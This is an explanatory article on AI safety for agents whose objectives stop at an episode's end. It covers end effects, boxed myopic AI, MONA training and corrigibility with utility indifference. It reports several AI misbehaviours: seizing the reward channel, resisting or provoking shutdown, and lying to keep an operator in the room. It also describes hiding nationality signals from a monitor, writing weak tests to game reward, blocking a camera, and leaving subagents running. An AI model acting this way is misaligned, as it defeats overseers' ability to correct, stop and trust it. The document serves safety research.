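# Delayed harms and unfinished commitments left behind by episode-bounded agents

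## What an episode-bounded agent is and what it can leave behind

An episode-bounded agent is a decision-maker, normally a computer program, that chooses its actions only for the reward they bring before a fixed end point. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying things out and receiving a numerical score. It matters to AI safety because a system with nothing to gain from the far future has less reason to make long-range plans against the people who run it. But the things an agent works on, such as pipes, contracts and running software, outlast the end point. The agent can put off problems, create dangers that show up later, or leave half-done work that other people were counting on.

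Writers on the problem favour different remedies. Some would keep the horizon short and confine the agent so that little of what it does affects the outside world. Others want a shutdown command that applies to everything the agent has built, plans that people can stop midway without lasting damage, or a penalty for the agent based on the condition in which it leaves the world. The disagreement starts from a simple calculation.

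### The objective and where it stops

A program that runs a water pump is an example of an *agent*. At each time step, it reads the *state*, meaning the facts about the pump and its surroundings that affect what happens next, such as pressure, wear and the level in the tank. It then takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in every state it might meet. An *episode* is a stretch of time steps, with a definite end, over which the agent's reward adds up. The *horizon* is the number of time steps in an episode, which is also how *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it.

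Write T for the last step. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where r₁ is the reward at step 1, and so on, and E is the average over whatever chance is involved. Nothing in the sum refers to step T + 1. A more general version of the objective makes the omission visible:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + V(s_T)]

Here s_T is the *final state*, the condition of the world when the episode ends, and V(s_T) is its *terminal value*, the worth the objective assigns to that condition. In the plain episodic objective, V is zero for every final state, so a pump in perfect order and a pump an hour from bursting count as equally good. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the return from step T onwards as zero and the end of the episode as a state that leads only to itself and gives no reward.

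Assigning zero value to everything after an episode ends does no harm in a game or a simulator, where the designer resets everything before the next run. The 2025 thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* states outright the assumption that one episode does not affect how the environment behaves in the next. A real pump has no reset, so whoever runs it next starts from the state in which the last episode left it.

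The term "episode-bounded" describes how a finished agent chooses, and training on short episodes does not guarantee that an agent will be episode-bounded. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* separates two meanings of "episode". One is the unit that developers would naturally call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user. The other is the span of time over which training directly penalises a model for failing to optimise. The two can differ. Carlsmith describes a set-up in which an agent can each day take 1 unit of reward for itself or pass 10 to the next day's agent, and reports tests of this kind by Krueger and colleagues. Simple policy-gradient agents learned to take the reward, as a one-day horizon predicts, but agents trained with another standard algorithm, Q-learning, learned with some settings to pass it on almost 90% of the time. A model's goals can also extend beyond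 the span that training directly penalises. A model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes could come to pursue gold coins for all time, because the two goals may score alike during those ten minutes.

### Three kinds of leftover

The simplest thing an episode-bounded agent can leave behind is a delayed harm. For example, a driver who is returning a leased car next month skips the oil change, and the next owner gets a worn engine.

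A risk of later harm is harder to see. If a camper leaves warm embers behind, probably nothing happens, but the woods will burn if the wind picks up overnight. When the camper leaves, there is a chance of damage but no damage yet to see.

An agent can also leave behind processes and commitments that are still running. Suppose a baker takes deposits for Saturday's wedding cakes and closes for good on Friday. Several families have planned their Saturday around a cake that nobody will bake, even though nothing is broken and no accident is coming. With software, what is still running may be able to act on its own. For example, a script that keeps placing orders every morning is a *subagent*, meaning a program, machine or other agent that the first agent started and that can act without it.

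We separate these because a person inspecting the final state has to check for each one differently. A mechanic can measure engine wear on the day of the inspection. Someone who finds embers has to predict whether they will start a fire. An inspector would learn of the baker's unfilled orders only from the order book or the customers, even if the ovens were spotless.

### The pump, worked through

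Suppose the agent runs its pump for ten steps. At each step it can maintain the pump and earn 1, or skip maintenance and earn 1.5, because the pump delivers water during the time maintenance would have taken. Each skip adds one unit of wear. The wear has no effect until step 15, when each unit costs 2 to repair.

| Policy | Return to step 10 | Bill at step 15 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always maintain | 10 | 0 | 10 |
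| Skip five times | 12.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Always skip | 15 | 20 | −5 |

Each skip adds 0.5 to the agent's return and 2 to the later bill. With k skips, the return is 10 + 0.5k and the balance after the later bill is 10 − 1.5k, so the agent does best at k = 10 and the pump's owner does best at k = 0. If the agent still operates the pump for ten steps but its objective counts rewards and costs up to step 14, always skipping remains the best policy. If the objective counts them up to step 15, never skipping becomes the best policy.

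Being episode-bounded is different from being impatient. Many agents use a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks each reward according to how far off it is. Suppose the pump agent had a discount factor of 0.9 per step and no end point. At step 1, the repair cost of 2 is fourteen steps away and weighs about 0.46, less than the 0.5 reward for skipping maintenance, so the agent skips. At step 2, the same cost weighs about 0.51, and the agent maintains the pump from then on. This agent leaves one unit of wear, compared with ten for the episode-bounded agent.

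This can happen without ill will or even a mistake. The agent may have a perfect model of the pump, including what happens at step 15, but that knowledge doesn't affect its actions because its objective doesn't count what happens then. Unlike a forgetful caretaker, the agent would not act differently if reminded.

If skipping instead earned 1, the same as maintaining, the agent would have no reason to prefer either. It might leave ten units of wear or none, depending on how it breaks ties. In this version the agent merely ignores the wear, while in the original version it gains by leaving the wear for later. Any penalty for wear, however small, would settle the tie in favour of maintenance, but when skipping earns 1.5, a penalty has no effect until it exceeds 0.5 per unit. A better optimiser will also find a profitable deferral more reliably, but it has no incentive to look for a harm that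 earns it nothing.

### When a person stops the agent

The end of an episode and a shutdown are separate events. The end of the episode is part of the problem the agent is solving, so a capable agent plans around it. A person shuts the agent down from outside, perhaps at a moment the agent had not planned for. An episode-bounded agent may still resist being stopped early, since it would lose the reward from the remaining steps. An episode can also end with the program still switched on and ready to begin another.

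Delayed harms and unfinished commitments also differ in how early shutdown affects them. If an operator stops the pump agent after step 6, it has earned 9 and left six units of wear, so early shutdown reduces the bill from 20 to 12. Another agent might take the pump apart at step 6 in order to reassemble it at step 7. If it is left to run, it hands over a working pump at step 10, but if it is stopped between those two steps, it leaves the pump in pieces. Limiting the agent's horizon doesn't prevent this, nor does an orderly shutdown procedure prevent the wear from ten steps of skipped maintenance.

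### End effects in planning and control

Operations researchers, who build mathematical models for planning, have dealt with the first half of this problem for decades under the name "end effects". Walker (1995), in *Evaluating End Effects for Linear and Integer Programs Using Infinite-Horizon Linear Programming*, examined models of decisions that recur indefinitely, including one the US Army used for manpower planning. Modellers cut such problems off at a finite date to make them solvable, but this can distort the decisions that come before the cutoff. Walker explains that the simplest method, truncation, assumes that resources created up to time T have no value after T, which is the same as setting the terminal value to zero. Murphy and Soyster (1986), in *End effects in capacity expansion models with finite horizons*, traced the bias to the fact that the firm lasts longer than the model's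 horizon.

The standard solution is to give V a nonzero value. A *terminal cost* penalizes a bad final state, and a *salvage value* credits what remains of use in a good one. Walker describes the salvage value as what a unit of a resource is worth in all the later periods the model leaves out. With a terminal cost of 2 per unit of wear, the pump agent's return from always skipping maintenance would be −5, and it would instead maintain the pump at every step.

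When an owner plans to sell a machine, the resale price can supply the missing term. Thompson's 1968 paper, *Optimal Maintenance Policy and Sale Date of a Machine*, valued a machine as its discounted production plus its discounted sale price, and found that the best policy at any moment is either maximum preventive maintenance or none. Wakutsu (2011), in *Maintaining Capital in the Presence of Obsolescence*, extended the model to intermediate levels of spending. In Wakutsu's solution, wear matters to the owner at the sale date only because it lowers the resale price. This assumes that buyers pay less for a worn asset. If buyers could not detect the wear, the same conditions would drive maintenance spending to zero by the sale date, and the owner would be in the same position as the pump agent. The paper's data on US office buildings show maintenance rising from about $1.0 per square foot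 at age 4 to $2.3 at age 36, then falling to $1.8 at age 43. The fall is not clean evidence that owners run buildings down before a sale, because obsolescence also reduces the benefit of upkeep.

Energy planning gives a starker case. Schmidt (2025), in *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight*, modelled a renewable power system over twelve monthly stages, with hydrogen stores to cover long spells of little wind and sun. Future cost after the twelfth stage is set to zero, so without a correction the planner would drain the stores before the year ended. Schmidt's correction has the planner choose a starting level and adds a very high penalty if the stores end the year at any other level. *Aging-Aware Battery Control via Convex Optimization* (2025) combines two penalties. The first is for ending with the battery above or below half capacity. The second, which the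 pump agent lacks, is for the battery's ageing and builds up with every unit of energy the controller charges or discharges.

End effects also create risks of later harm. In *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control*, Melhani, Grüne and colleagues (2026) had a planner set the level of social contact in a simulated epidemic, weighing deaths and hospital overload against economic loss over the next 30, 60, 90 or 120 days. The longer plans held the lockdown for longer, but each reopened too early as its last day approached, because the calculation left out everything after that day. In their model, even a few infections grow exponentially once society is fully open, so a plan can end with very few infections and still lead to an outbreak.

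Melhani and colleagues avoid most of the damage by making a new plan every day and carrying out only its first day. The end of the planning window therefore moves a day later each day, and the realised cost varied by less than 0.15% across windows of 7 to 70 days. This technique, model predictive control, is widely used, but it offers little reassurance about an episode-bounded agent, because that agent's episode does end.

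Choosing the terminal value is the hard part. Walker warns that badly chosen salvage values can distort decisions more than plain truncation does, and Schmidt concedes that the storage target is a coarse approximation that may also bias the plan. In *Model Building Techniques for the Correction of End Effects* (1983), Grinold compared four methods and preferred dual equilibrium, but admitted that it was not simple. Murphy and Soyster then found situations in which a conceptually simpler method did as well. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (2022) describes terminal costs and constraints as the most common modification in predictive control, but points out that engineers must redesign them whenever the running costs change. It proposes giving less weight to the later steps of each plan instead. Control theory therefore offers a well-tested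 way to use a terminal value, but someone who knows what the final state is worth still has to set it.

### What learning agents did near the time limit

The same behaviour appeared in agents that learned by trial and error. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) observed that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked what control theorists knew about finite horizons. They gave simulated agents an extra input, the time remaining in the episode, and compared them with agents that lacked it. The algorithms are old now, but the study still clearly shows how an agent behaves when it knows that its episode is about to end.

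Their smallest example has two states. In state A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, where it receives a reward of -1 at every step. An agent without a clock does best by staying in A, but one with a clock can learn to wait until the last step and then jump. It finishes with a return of 1, in a state where it would receive -1 per step forever if the episode continued.

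In another task, a car sat in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Waiting had a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking had an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of causing a collision. The agent with a clock learned to choose between them based on the time left and the distance to go, so the risk it accepted depended on the deadline.

The best-known result concerns Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. In 300-step episodes, an agent with a clock reliably learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot would generally have fallen over if the simulation had continued. An agent without a clock did not learn to do this. Knowing the deadline matters for a last-moment gamble like this, but the pump agent needs no clock because each skip earns reward whenever it happens.

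The robot's final dive is the correct solution if the task ends at step 300, but a fault if the robot is needed afterward. When the limit exists only to make training convenient, Pardo and colleagues add the agent's estimate of the last state's value, discounted to the present, to the return. This restores the V that the plain objective leaves out. An agent trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction, treating runs that hit a maximum length as segments of longer episodes.

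The agent learned this terminal value, so nobody had to work out by hand what ending upright was worth. But the value covers only the reward that the same agent would have earned by continuing. A fall lowered it because a fallen robot stops hopping. If the final leap had cracked a floor that only another machine would use later, the terminal value would have been the same.

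## The case that a bounded horizon is protection enough

An agent that ignores everything after its last step may ruin a pump, but it also gains nothing from controlling anything after that step. People who worry about AI systems taking power from their operators can reasonably care more about this missing incentive than about the damage to the pump.

Suppose a very capable program receives reward whenever its operators judge that it has done a task well, and it maximises reward over its whole lifetime. It could do the tasks, but it could also take control of whatever issues the reward, set the reward to its maximum and stop anyone from interfering. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, call this "reward hijacking" and regard it as the correct behaviour for a reward maximiser that can manage it. They connect it with Omohundro's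 instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any goal is likely to seek power, because power makes most goals easier to reach.

A short horizon weakens a program's motive to take over. If its reward stops counting on Thursday, a takeover that succeeds on Friday earns no reward, even if the program is able to carry it out. For the same reason, the program gains nothing by hiding copies of itself or saving money for next year. The argument applies to very intelligent programs as well as weak ones, and it doesn't require anyone to write down human values first.

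A program with a bounded horizon might still gain power and benefit from it within the same episode, for instance by breaking into the machine that issues its reward. Cohen and colleagues try to remove this one remaining risk with a locked door.

### Boxed Myopic AI

Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the program prints text on a screen, and the operator types text back and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no outside connection, and the room blocks every known route by which information could leave. When the operator presses the button to open the only door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the program receives 0 for every remaining step. A time limit ends the episode if nobody presses the button. The next episode begins only when an operator returns and starts it, and the door then locks again.

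Some tasks, such as proposing a research agenda, have no automatic score, so the human operator is there to judge the result, not to act as a guard.

The safety argument is that the program cannot raise its total reward by changing the outside world. It picks its actions only to maximise the current episode's reward. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then every reward for the episode is fixed.

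Cohen and colleagues draw this as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. During an episode, arrows run from the program's actions to the state of the room, and from the room to the rewards. Arrows connect the room and the outside world only between episodes, so no path runs from an action to the outside world and back to a reward in the same episode. An action in episode 5 can change the outside world and so affect the rewards of episode 6, but the program ignores those rewards when it chooses the action.

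The program maximizes expected reward within each episode, with a terminal value of zero. It calculates that expected reward using a *world-model*, a hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from which actions. It assigns a probability to every hypothesis on an infinite list, updates the probabilities as evidence comes in, and plans each episode with the most probable hypothesis.

The program also has to learn, so a human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes. The program hands over control more often when it expects to learn more by doing so, and the chance of a handover falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the program eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, so the design does not achieve safety by making the program useless.

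### From the causal graph to a theorem

The causal graph describes the real situation, but the program plans with its own model, which could be wrong in a dangerous way. For example, the model might treat the reward as the number that a certain memory cell in the computer ends up holding, rather than the number that the operator types. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. Under the memory-cell hypothesis, though, the program could gain by persuading the operator to start something outside that would later alter the cell.

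Since evidence cannot distinguish the two, Cohen and colleagues make the program favour hypotheses that need little memory during an episode. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, it can use only a work tape with ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can use an unlimited tape but cannot output rewards. The model's starting probability includes a factor β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells make that probability about a thousand times smaller.

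A model can wait until the episode ends to compute what happened outside the room, so it needs the short tape only to simulate the room. A model that makes the episode's rewards depend on outside events has to compute those events before it outputs the rewards, which should take more cells on the tape.

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if what it treats as reward matches some real-world quantity that does not depend on outside events caused by actions in the same episode. The number the operator types is such a quantity, but the later contents of a memory cell that the operator has unwittingly helped to alter are not.

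Their main safety theorem is

lim (β → 0) P[from some episode onwards, every model the program plans with is benign] = 1

A harsh enough penalty on memory can bring the probability that the program will eventually plan only with benign models as close to 1 as desired. Besides the usual assumption that nobody has tampered with the computer, the theorem needs two others. The first is that the program's list of hypotheses includes the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting. The second, the Space Requirements Assumption, is that any model that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory than the true model.

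Given these assumptions, the proof is short. With enough evidence, the chosen model becomes as accurate as required. With a small enough β, it probably ends up using no more memory than the true model. Under the second assumption, an accurate model that was not benign would use more memory than that, so the chosen model must be benign.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in a public ranking of programs on standard reinforcement learning tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median. Network width generally rose with the size of the task, from 20 units for a task with 2 state variables to 1,600 for one with 24, although another task with 24 variables needed only 400. This is weak support, because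 the assumption is about how a model of a room compares with a model of the same room plus part of the world outside, and Cohen and colleagues had found no data on that comparison.

The theorem also doesn't specify the episode after which the program is safe. For the period before it, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the program will soon learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems plausible, but they have not proved it. No one can run the algorithm as written, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues present it as a guide for designing practical systems later.

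### What the operator carries out of the room

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem only rules out a motive for steering the outside world. It doesn't show that the program has a motive to protect that world, so the program may have no reason to warn anyone about a hazard it notices.

Suppose the operator asks for a cheap way to waterproof a school's flat roof. The program argues persuasively for a coating. The operator enters a reward of 0.9, leaves, and has the roof coated. The coating traps damp, and eight years later the beams are rotten. The program's world-model was benign throughout, since the reward came from a number typed inside the room, and the program never planned to rot the beams. But if a sound proposal would have earned only 0.85 because it cost more, the program had an incentive to recommend the coating, just as the pump agent had one to skip maintenance.

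The harm affects the program's choice only to the extent that the operator can recognise it before opening the door. Cohen and colleagues accept this, and say that the program has an incentive to offer a convincing solution, which needs to be correct only to the extent that the operator is good at judging correctness.

Cohen made the stronger claim that the program itself was "benign" when he first presented the design on a forum for AI alignment researchers (*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, 2019). Wei Dai, a commenter, objected that such a program would still manipulate the operator's mind to get maximum reward if it could. The revised title uses "unambitious", which Cohen explains is the property he has formally shown, though he suspects the program is also benign.

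Dai also found a case in which the door gives the program a reason to answer falsely. Suppose an operator with worrying symptoms asks whether they need emergency treatment, and the right answer is yes. If the program says yes, the operator will leave and the program will get 0 for the rest of the episode, so it does better to say no. This is worse than indifference, because the rule that removes the incentive to influence the outside world creates an incentive to keep the operator in the room. Cohen conceded that the design suits only tasks whose results the operator can turn into a reward without leaving.

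Cohen and colleagues also consider a more hostile program, one that threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high reward, and that has no incentive to call the damage off afterwards. They reply that the program can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This reply works against an open threat, but it doesn't help an operator who believes the advice is good, and an operator who never acts on any advice has no use for the program.

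### Correcting mistakes over later episodes

Cohen and colleagues have a stronger answer to the faulty plan. They argue that if a program deceives its operator but seeks no power in the outside world, people can keep adjusting the system until it works. If operators discover that an earlier solution was faulty, they can return with a better understanding of the problem and ask for a new proposal. In the next episode, they can ask for the best argument that this proposal will fail. If the argument convinces them, what they learn helps them judge the next proposal, and they can repeat the process.

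For many tasks, a bounded horizon is good protection. If an agent's code crashes the morning after the episode ends, the operators lose a day but learn from the failure. The agent has no stake in whether anybody finds its earlier mistakes, so it lacks the reason to sabotage the investigation that a program seeking lasting power might have.

Whether later episodes can correct a mistake depends on how soon it appears. If operators act on one proposal a week and a certain kind of flaw takes eight years to appear, they will have acted on more than 400 proposals before they see the first failure. Many of those proposals could share the flaw, in which case the later episodes will have helped to spread the mistake they were supposed to correct.

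The operators' method of correcting faulty plans also depends on the mistakes being survivable. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that safety in the limit is easier to obtain than it sounds, provided that nothing goes irreversibly wrong first. He reasoned that a wrong model loses probability whenever its predictions fail, so the program can act on it only finitely many times. Cohen replied that he had looked for a proof in which the program does not have to try dangerous actions to learn that they are bad. That addresses the program's own errors, but the operators still correct faulty plans by trial and error, and a single release of an invasive species can do irreversible harm.

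The operators can improve their odds of catching a delayed harm by asking for objections before they act. In their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues suggest putting two programs in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens before the debate ends. One program then earns reward for pointing out the damp under the coating. This could catch the harm eight years before it appears, if the operators can follow the objection and weigh it correctly.

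Another variant rewards the program for making the operator a better forecaster. The operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability, and the program tries to make that probability as accurate as possible, judged by its own prediction of the outcome. The program treats the record of real outcomes as something it cannot influence, so it has no incentive to rig them. This uses the program's knowledge of the distant future without rewarding it for what happens then. It is less clear how the scheme would handle an event that the program's own advice causes, such as the rot in the roof.

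Boxed Myopic AI makes a strong case that a bounded horizon protects against one danger, but a weaker case that it protects against leftover harm. It also leaves out most of the agents that create such harm directly. A program that runs a pump, places orders or starts other programs affects the outside world during its episode. Its actions can change that world in a way that returns as reward before the episode ends, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

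### Putting an overseer's foresight into every step

A different proposal drops the sealed room and makes the horizon shorter still. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Where ordinary reinforcement learning counts every reward up to the end of the episode, MONA trains an agent to choose the action at step i that maximises only

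r_i + A_i

where A_i is the *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may be a person or another AI system. The agent gets no credit for rewards that arrive later, so all its training towards distant results comes from the overseer's judgement.

This has the same form as a one-step episode with a nonzero terminal value. The overseer supplies the missing value after every action and can include costs that arise after the whole task ends. The pump's overseer could subtract the later repair bill as soon as the agent skips maintenance.

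Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA against *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent combines several steps to score highly in a way its designers would not want. They prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

They then compared the two methods in three settings. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and gave both methods the same feedback.

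In the programming experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a piece of code, then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, but not for how well they covered the problem. Over ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write simple tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the researchers had prompted the model to behave as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

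The loan experiment tested for hidden messages. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the invented data, the correct decision matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 under both methods, so the monitor detected almost no mentions by either model.

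The ordinarily trained model nevertheless scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance fell sharply. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 favourably, but stressed how little money was left when the teacher was English and otherwise identical. Across five runs, MONA models reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to their performance.

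In the third experiment, an agent pushed boxes into a hole under a camera in a small grid. The episode was supposed to end after one box, which earned a reward of 1. An agent with a longer horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then earn the reward for both. An agent with a one-step horizon and accurate approval pushed in a single box. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, there was some horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

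Farquhar and colleagues also report a fourth experiment, which was inconclusive. They expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude across a series of auctions, but the bidders never settled into collusion under either method.

These results are good evidence that MONA can stop an agent from setting up a trick in one step and exploiting it in another. The evidence about delayed harm is only indirect, because none of the experiments included harm that occurred after the episode ended.

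### Which delayed costs approval can price

MONA can penalise an action for delayed harm if the overseer foresees the harm when judging the action. Engine wear with a known repair bill is an easy case. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect foresight, a MONA agent performs as well over the whole task as an agent that optimises the task directly. When approval is based on an expert's way of acting, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

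Letting events run to see what happens could improve the overseer's foresight, but it can also undo the protection. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a second, frozen copy of the model make the decision, and used that decision's score as approval for the summary. The model soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy responded to the signal. Approval therefore has to depend on whether an action looks wise in advance. An overseer who wants to penalize the agent for the rotten beams must predict them, because rewarding the agent according to the beams' actual state would bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

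Carlsmith points out that an evaluator may be able to predict that a model's behaviour will probably make a company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to others. Observing the results after three years would show whether it had. MONA is therefore most likely to miss harms to people the overseer is not thinking about.

A MONA agent can also still gain by influencing the approval itself, making a human judge think that an action will turn out well, as with the convincing roof plan. MONA offers no protection when a single step does the damage. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. That may be feasible for a line in a spreadsheet, but it is much harder for launching a program that will run for months.

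Unfinished work poses a different difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues expect that in many cases the overseer should judge an action by assuming that the agent will carry on afterwards. If somebody shuts the agent down while the pump is in pieces, the overseer will have approved taking it apart on a false assumption. An overseer could allow for the chance of interruption, but the method doesn't require it.

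Relying on an overseer's foresight reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who could not see its merit would not have approved it. In January 2025 they judged that MONA was probably unnecessary for systems of that time and proposed it for much stronger ones. They also do not claim that it is a complete guarantee, because a short-sighted agent can stumble on the first half of a long trick if that half earns reward, although they consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for tricks.

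### Whether training produces an episode-bounded agent

BoMAI maximises the reward of one episode because its designers wrote that objective into the algorithm. Developers of practical systems instead train a network and hope it learns the intended horizon. The Q-learning agents that learned to pass reward to the next day show that training can produce the wrong horizon even in a simple set-up.

The forum post *Non-myopia stories* describes other ways an agent could come to pursue goals beyond its episode, using an imaginary program rewarded for the stamps it collects each day. Training might favour the goal "collect stamps indefinitely" because it is simpler than "collect stamps until 11:59 pm today". Developers might also select for longer horizons by accident. If they train 100 stamp collectors and every 50 days replace the worst 50 with copies of the best, they favour programs that sacrifice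 a few stamps today for more next week. The post doesn't estimate how often these things would happen.

Carlsmith gives the main reason to doubt that a model will develop goals that extend past the episode. Training applies no direct pressure to value anything after the episode, and it penalises a model that gives up reward within the episode for something later, unless the model is deliberately gaming its training. He still suspects that longer episodes make longer goals somewhat more likely, because a model trained on month-long tasks gets more practice at thinking about the future. He describes part of this suspicion as a hazy intuition that he cannot easily justify.

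Approval adds a complication, which *Non-myopia stories* takes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose a programmer rewards a model for each new software feature according to how many users the feature will probably attract. The model can score well by learning to forecast user growth and choosing features that increase it. The model then picks actions for their long-term effects, although it was trained only one step at a time.

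Defenders of short-horizon training largely accept this, but argue that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in reward. A small error in a long-run reward can make a takeover worthwhile for the agent, while a takeover under approval would require an overseer to endorse the steps leading to it. Ngo's side answers that an overseer of a highly capable agent would have to judge each step by its predicted results, so the same mistake could lead the overseer to endorse a whole series of steps. The defenders' argument is convincing when the overseer understands the work better than the agent does, but weakens as that advantage shrinks.

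If training did produce a stamp collector with an unlimited horizon, its operators would lose the protection of the short horizon without gaining a program they could trust to maintain their equipment. The program would have a reason to leave other programs running after its episode if they collected stamps, but it would maintain a pump only if the pump helped it get more stamps.

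## The case that shutdown must reach everything the agent has built

Switching off an agent achieves little if the things it built keep running. An operator who catches the stamp collector misbehaving can switch it off, but if it has already started fifty other programs that order stamps, those programs will keep ordering, and the operator has to track them down one by one.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out basic requirements for an AI system that people can control, one of which is that shutdown must reach everything the system has built. They expected programmers to get an advanced system's goals wrong on the first attempt. Programmers can stop an ordinary faulty program and rewrite it. But a system that understood that the rewrite would change its goal would usually have a reason to prevent it, because it would achieve less of its present goal once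 it had a different one.

Soares and colleagues describe four properties of a *corrigible* agent. It at least tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault. Finally, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct the system or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

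Without the fourth property, an agent could shut down promptly whenever asked and still leave a copy with no off switch to continue its work. Soares and colleagues consider a failure to achieve corrigibility reason enough to abandon a project.

Soares and colleagues reject penalising the agent for every unstoppable thing it builds, because the agent would then gain by finding something that does the same job but falls outside the penalty's definition. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for a loophole.

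### Three steps and two utility functions

Soares and colleagues reduce the problem to three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Then the agent takes a final action, a₂. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible sequence of action, observation and action, and the agent chooses its actions to maximize the expected value of that number.

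Soares and colleagues consider how to combine two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want, and it may contain mistakes. The shutdown one, U_S, scores how well the agent shuts down. They assume the programmers already have a good U_S, but admit this is unrealistic, since it is unclear what shutting down should mean when, say, a building is half finished.

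The combined utility function, U, has to meet at least five requirements:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to stop anyone from pressing the button.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause somebody else to press it.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents, and successors that replace it, only to the extent that they obey shutdown commands as well.
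5. In all other respects, the agent maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. The agent's behavior then depends on how much a successful shutdown is worth to it. If normal operation is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 0, the agent gains by locking the programmers out of the room with the button. If shutdown is worth 200 instead, the agent gains by getting itself shut down, and if it can't reach the button, it might do something harmful so that the programmers press it. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up some utility to prevent a press if the value of shutdown is low enough, and to cause one if the value is high enough.

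At exactly 100, the agent has neither motive. But the right number changes as the agent works. If the agent wins a lottery, for example, it can achieve more by continuing, so a shutdown value of 100 becomes too low.

### Making the agent indifferent to the button

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a correction to an agent's utility function that changes with the agent's prospects. In his example, a person with a finger on a detonator is ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. An AI that stands to lose from the explosion has a reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong's solution, utility indifference, adjusts the utility function so that the AI expects the same utility whether or not the explosion happens.

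Soares and colleagues adapt the idea to their three steps. Let v_N(a₁) be the utility the agent expects from U_N if it takes action a₁ and nobody presses the button. Let v_S(a₁) be the utility it expects from U_S if somebody does. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a correction:

f(a₁) = v_N(a₁) − v_S(a₁)

The first term compensates the agent for the normal utility it will miss. The second subtracts the score it expects for shutting down, so it has no reason to seek a shutdown either. An agent that wins the lottery gets more compensation, because v_N has gone up.

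The correction depends only on the first action, so it can't affect which final action is best. Once somebody presses the button, the agent does whatever U_S ranks highest, which meets the first requirement.

The agent's behaviour before that follows from a short calculation. If nobody presses the button, the expected utility of a₁ is v_N(a₁). If somebody does, it is

v_S(a₁) + f(a₁) = v_S(a₁) + v_N(a₁) − v_S(a₁) = v_N(a₁)

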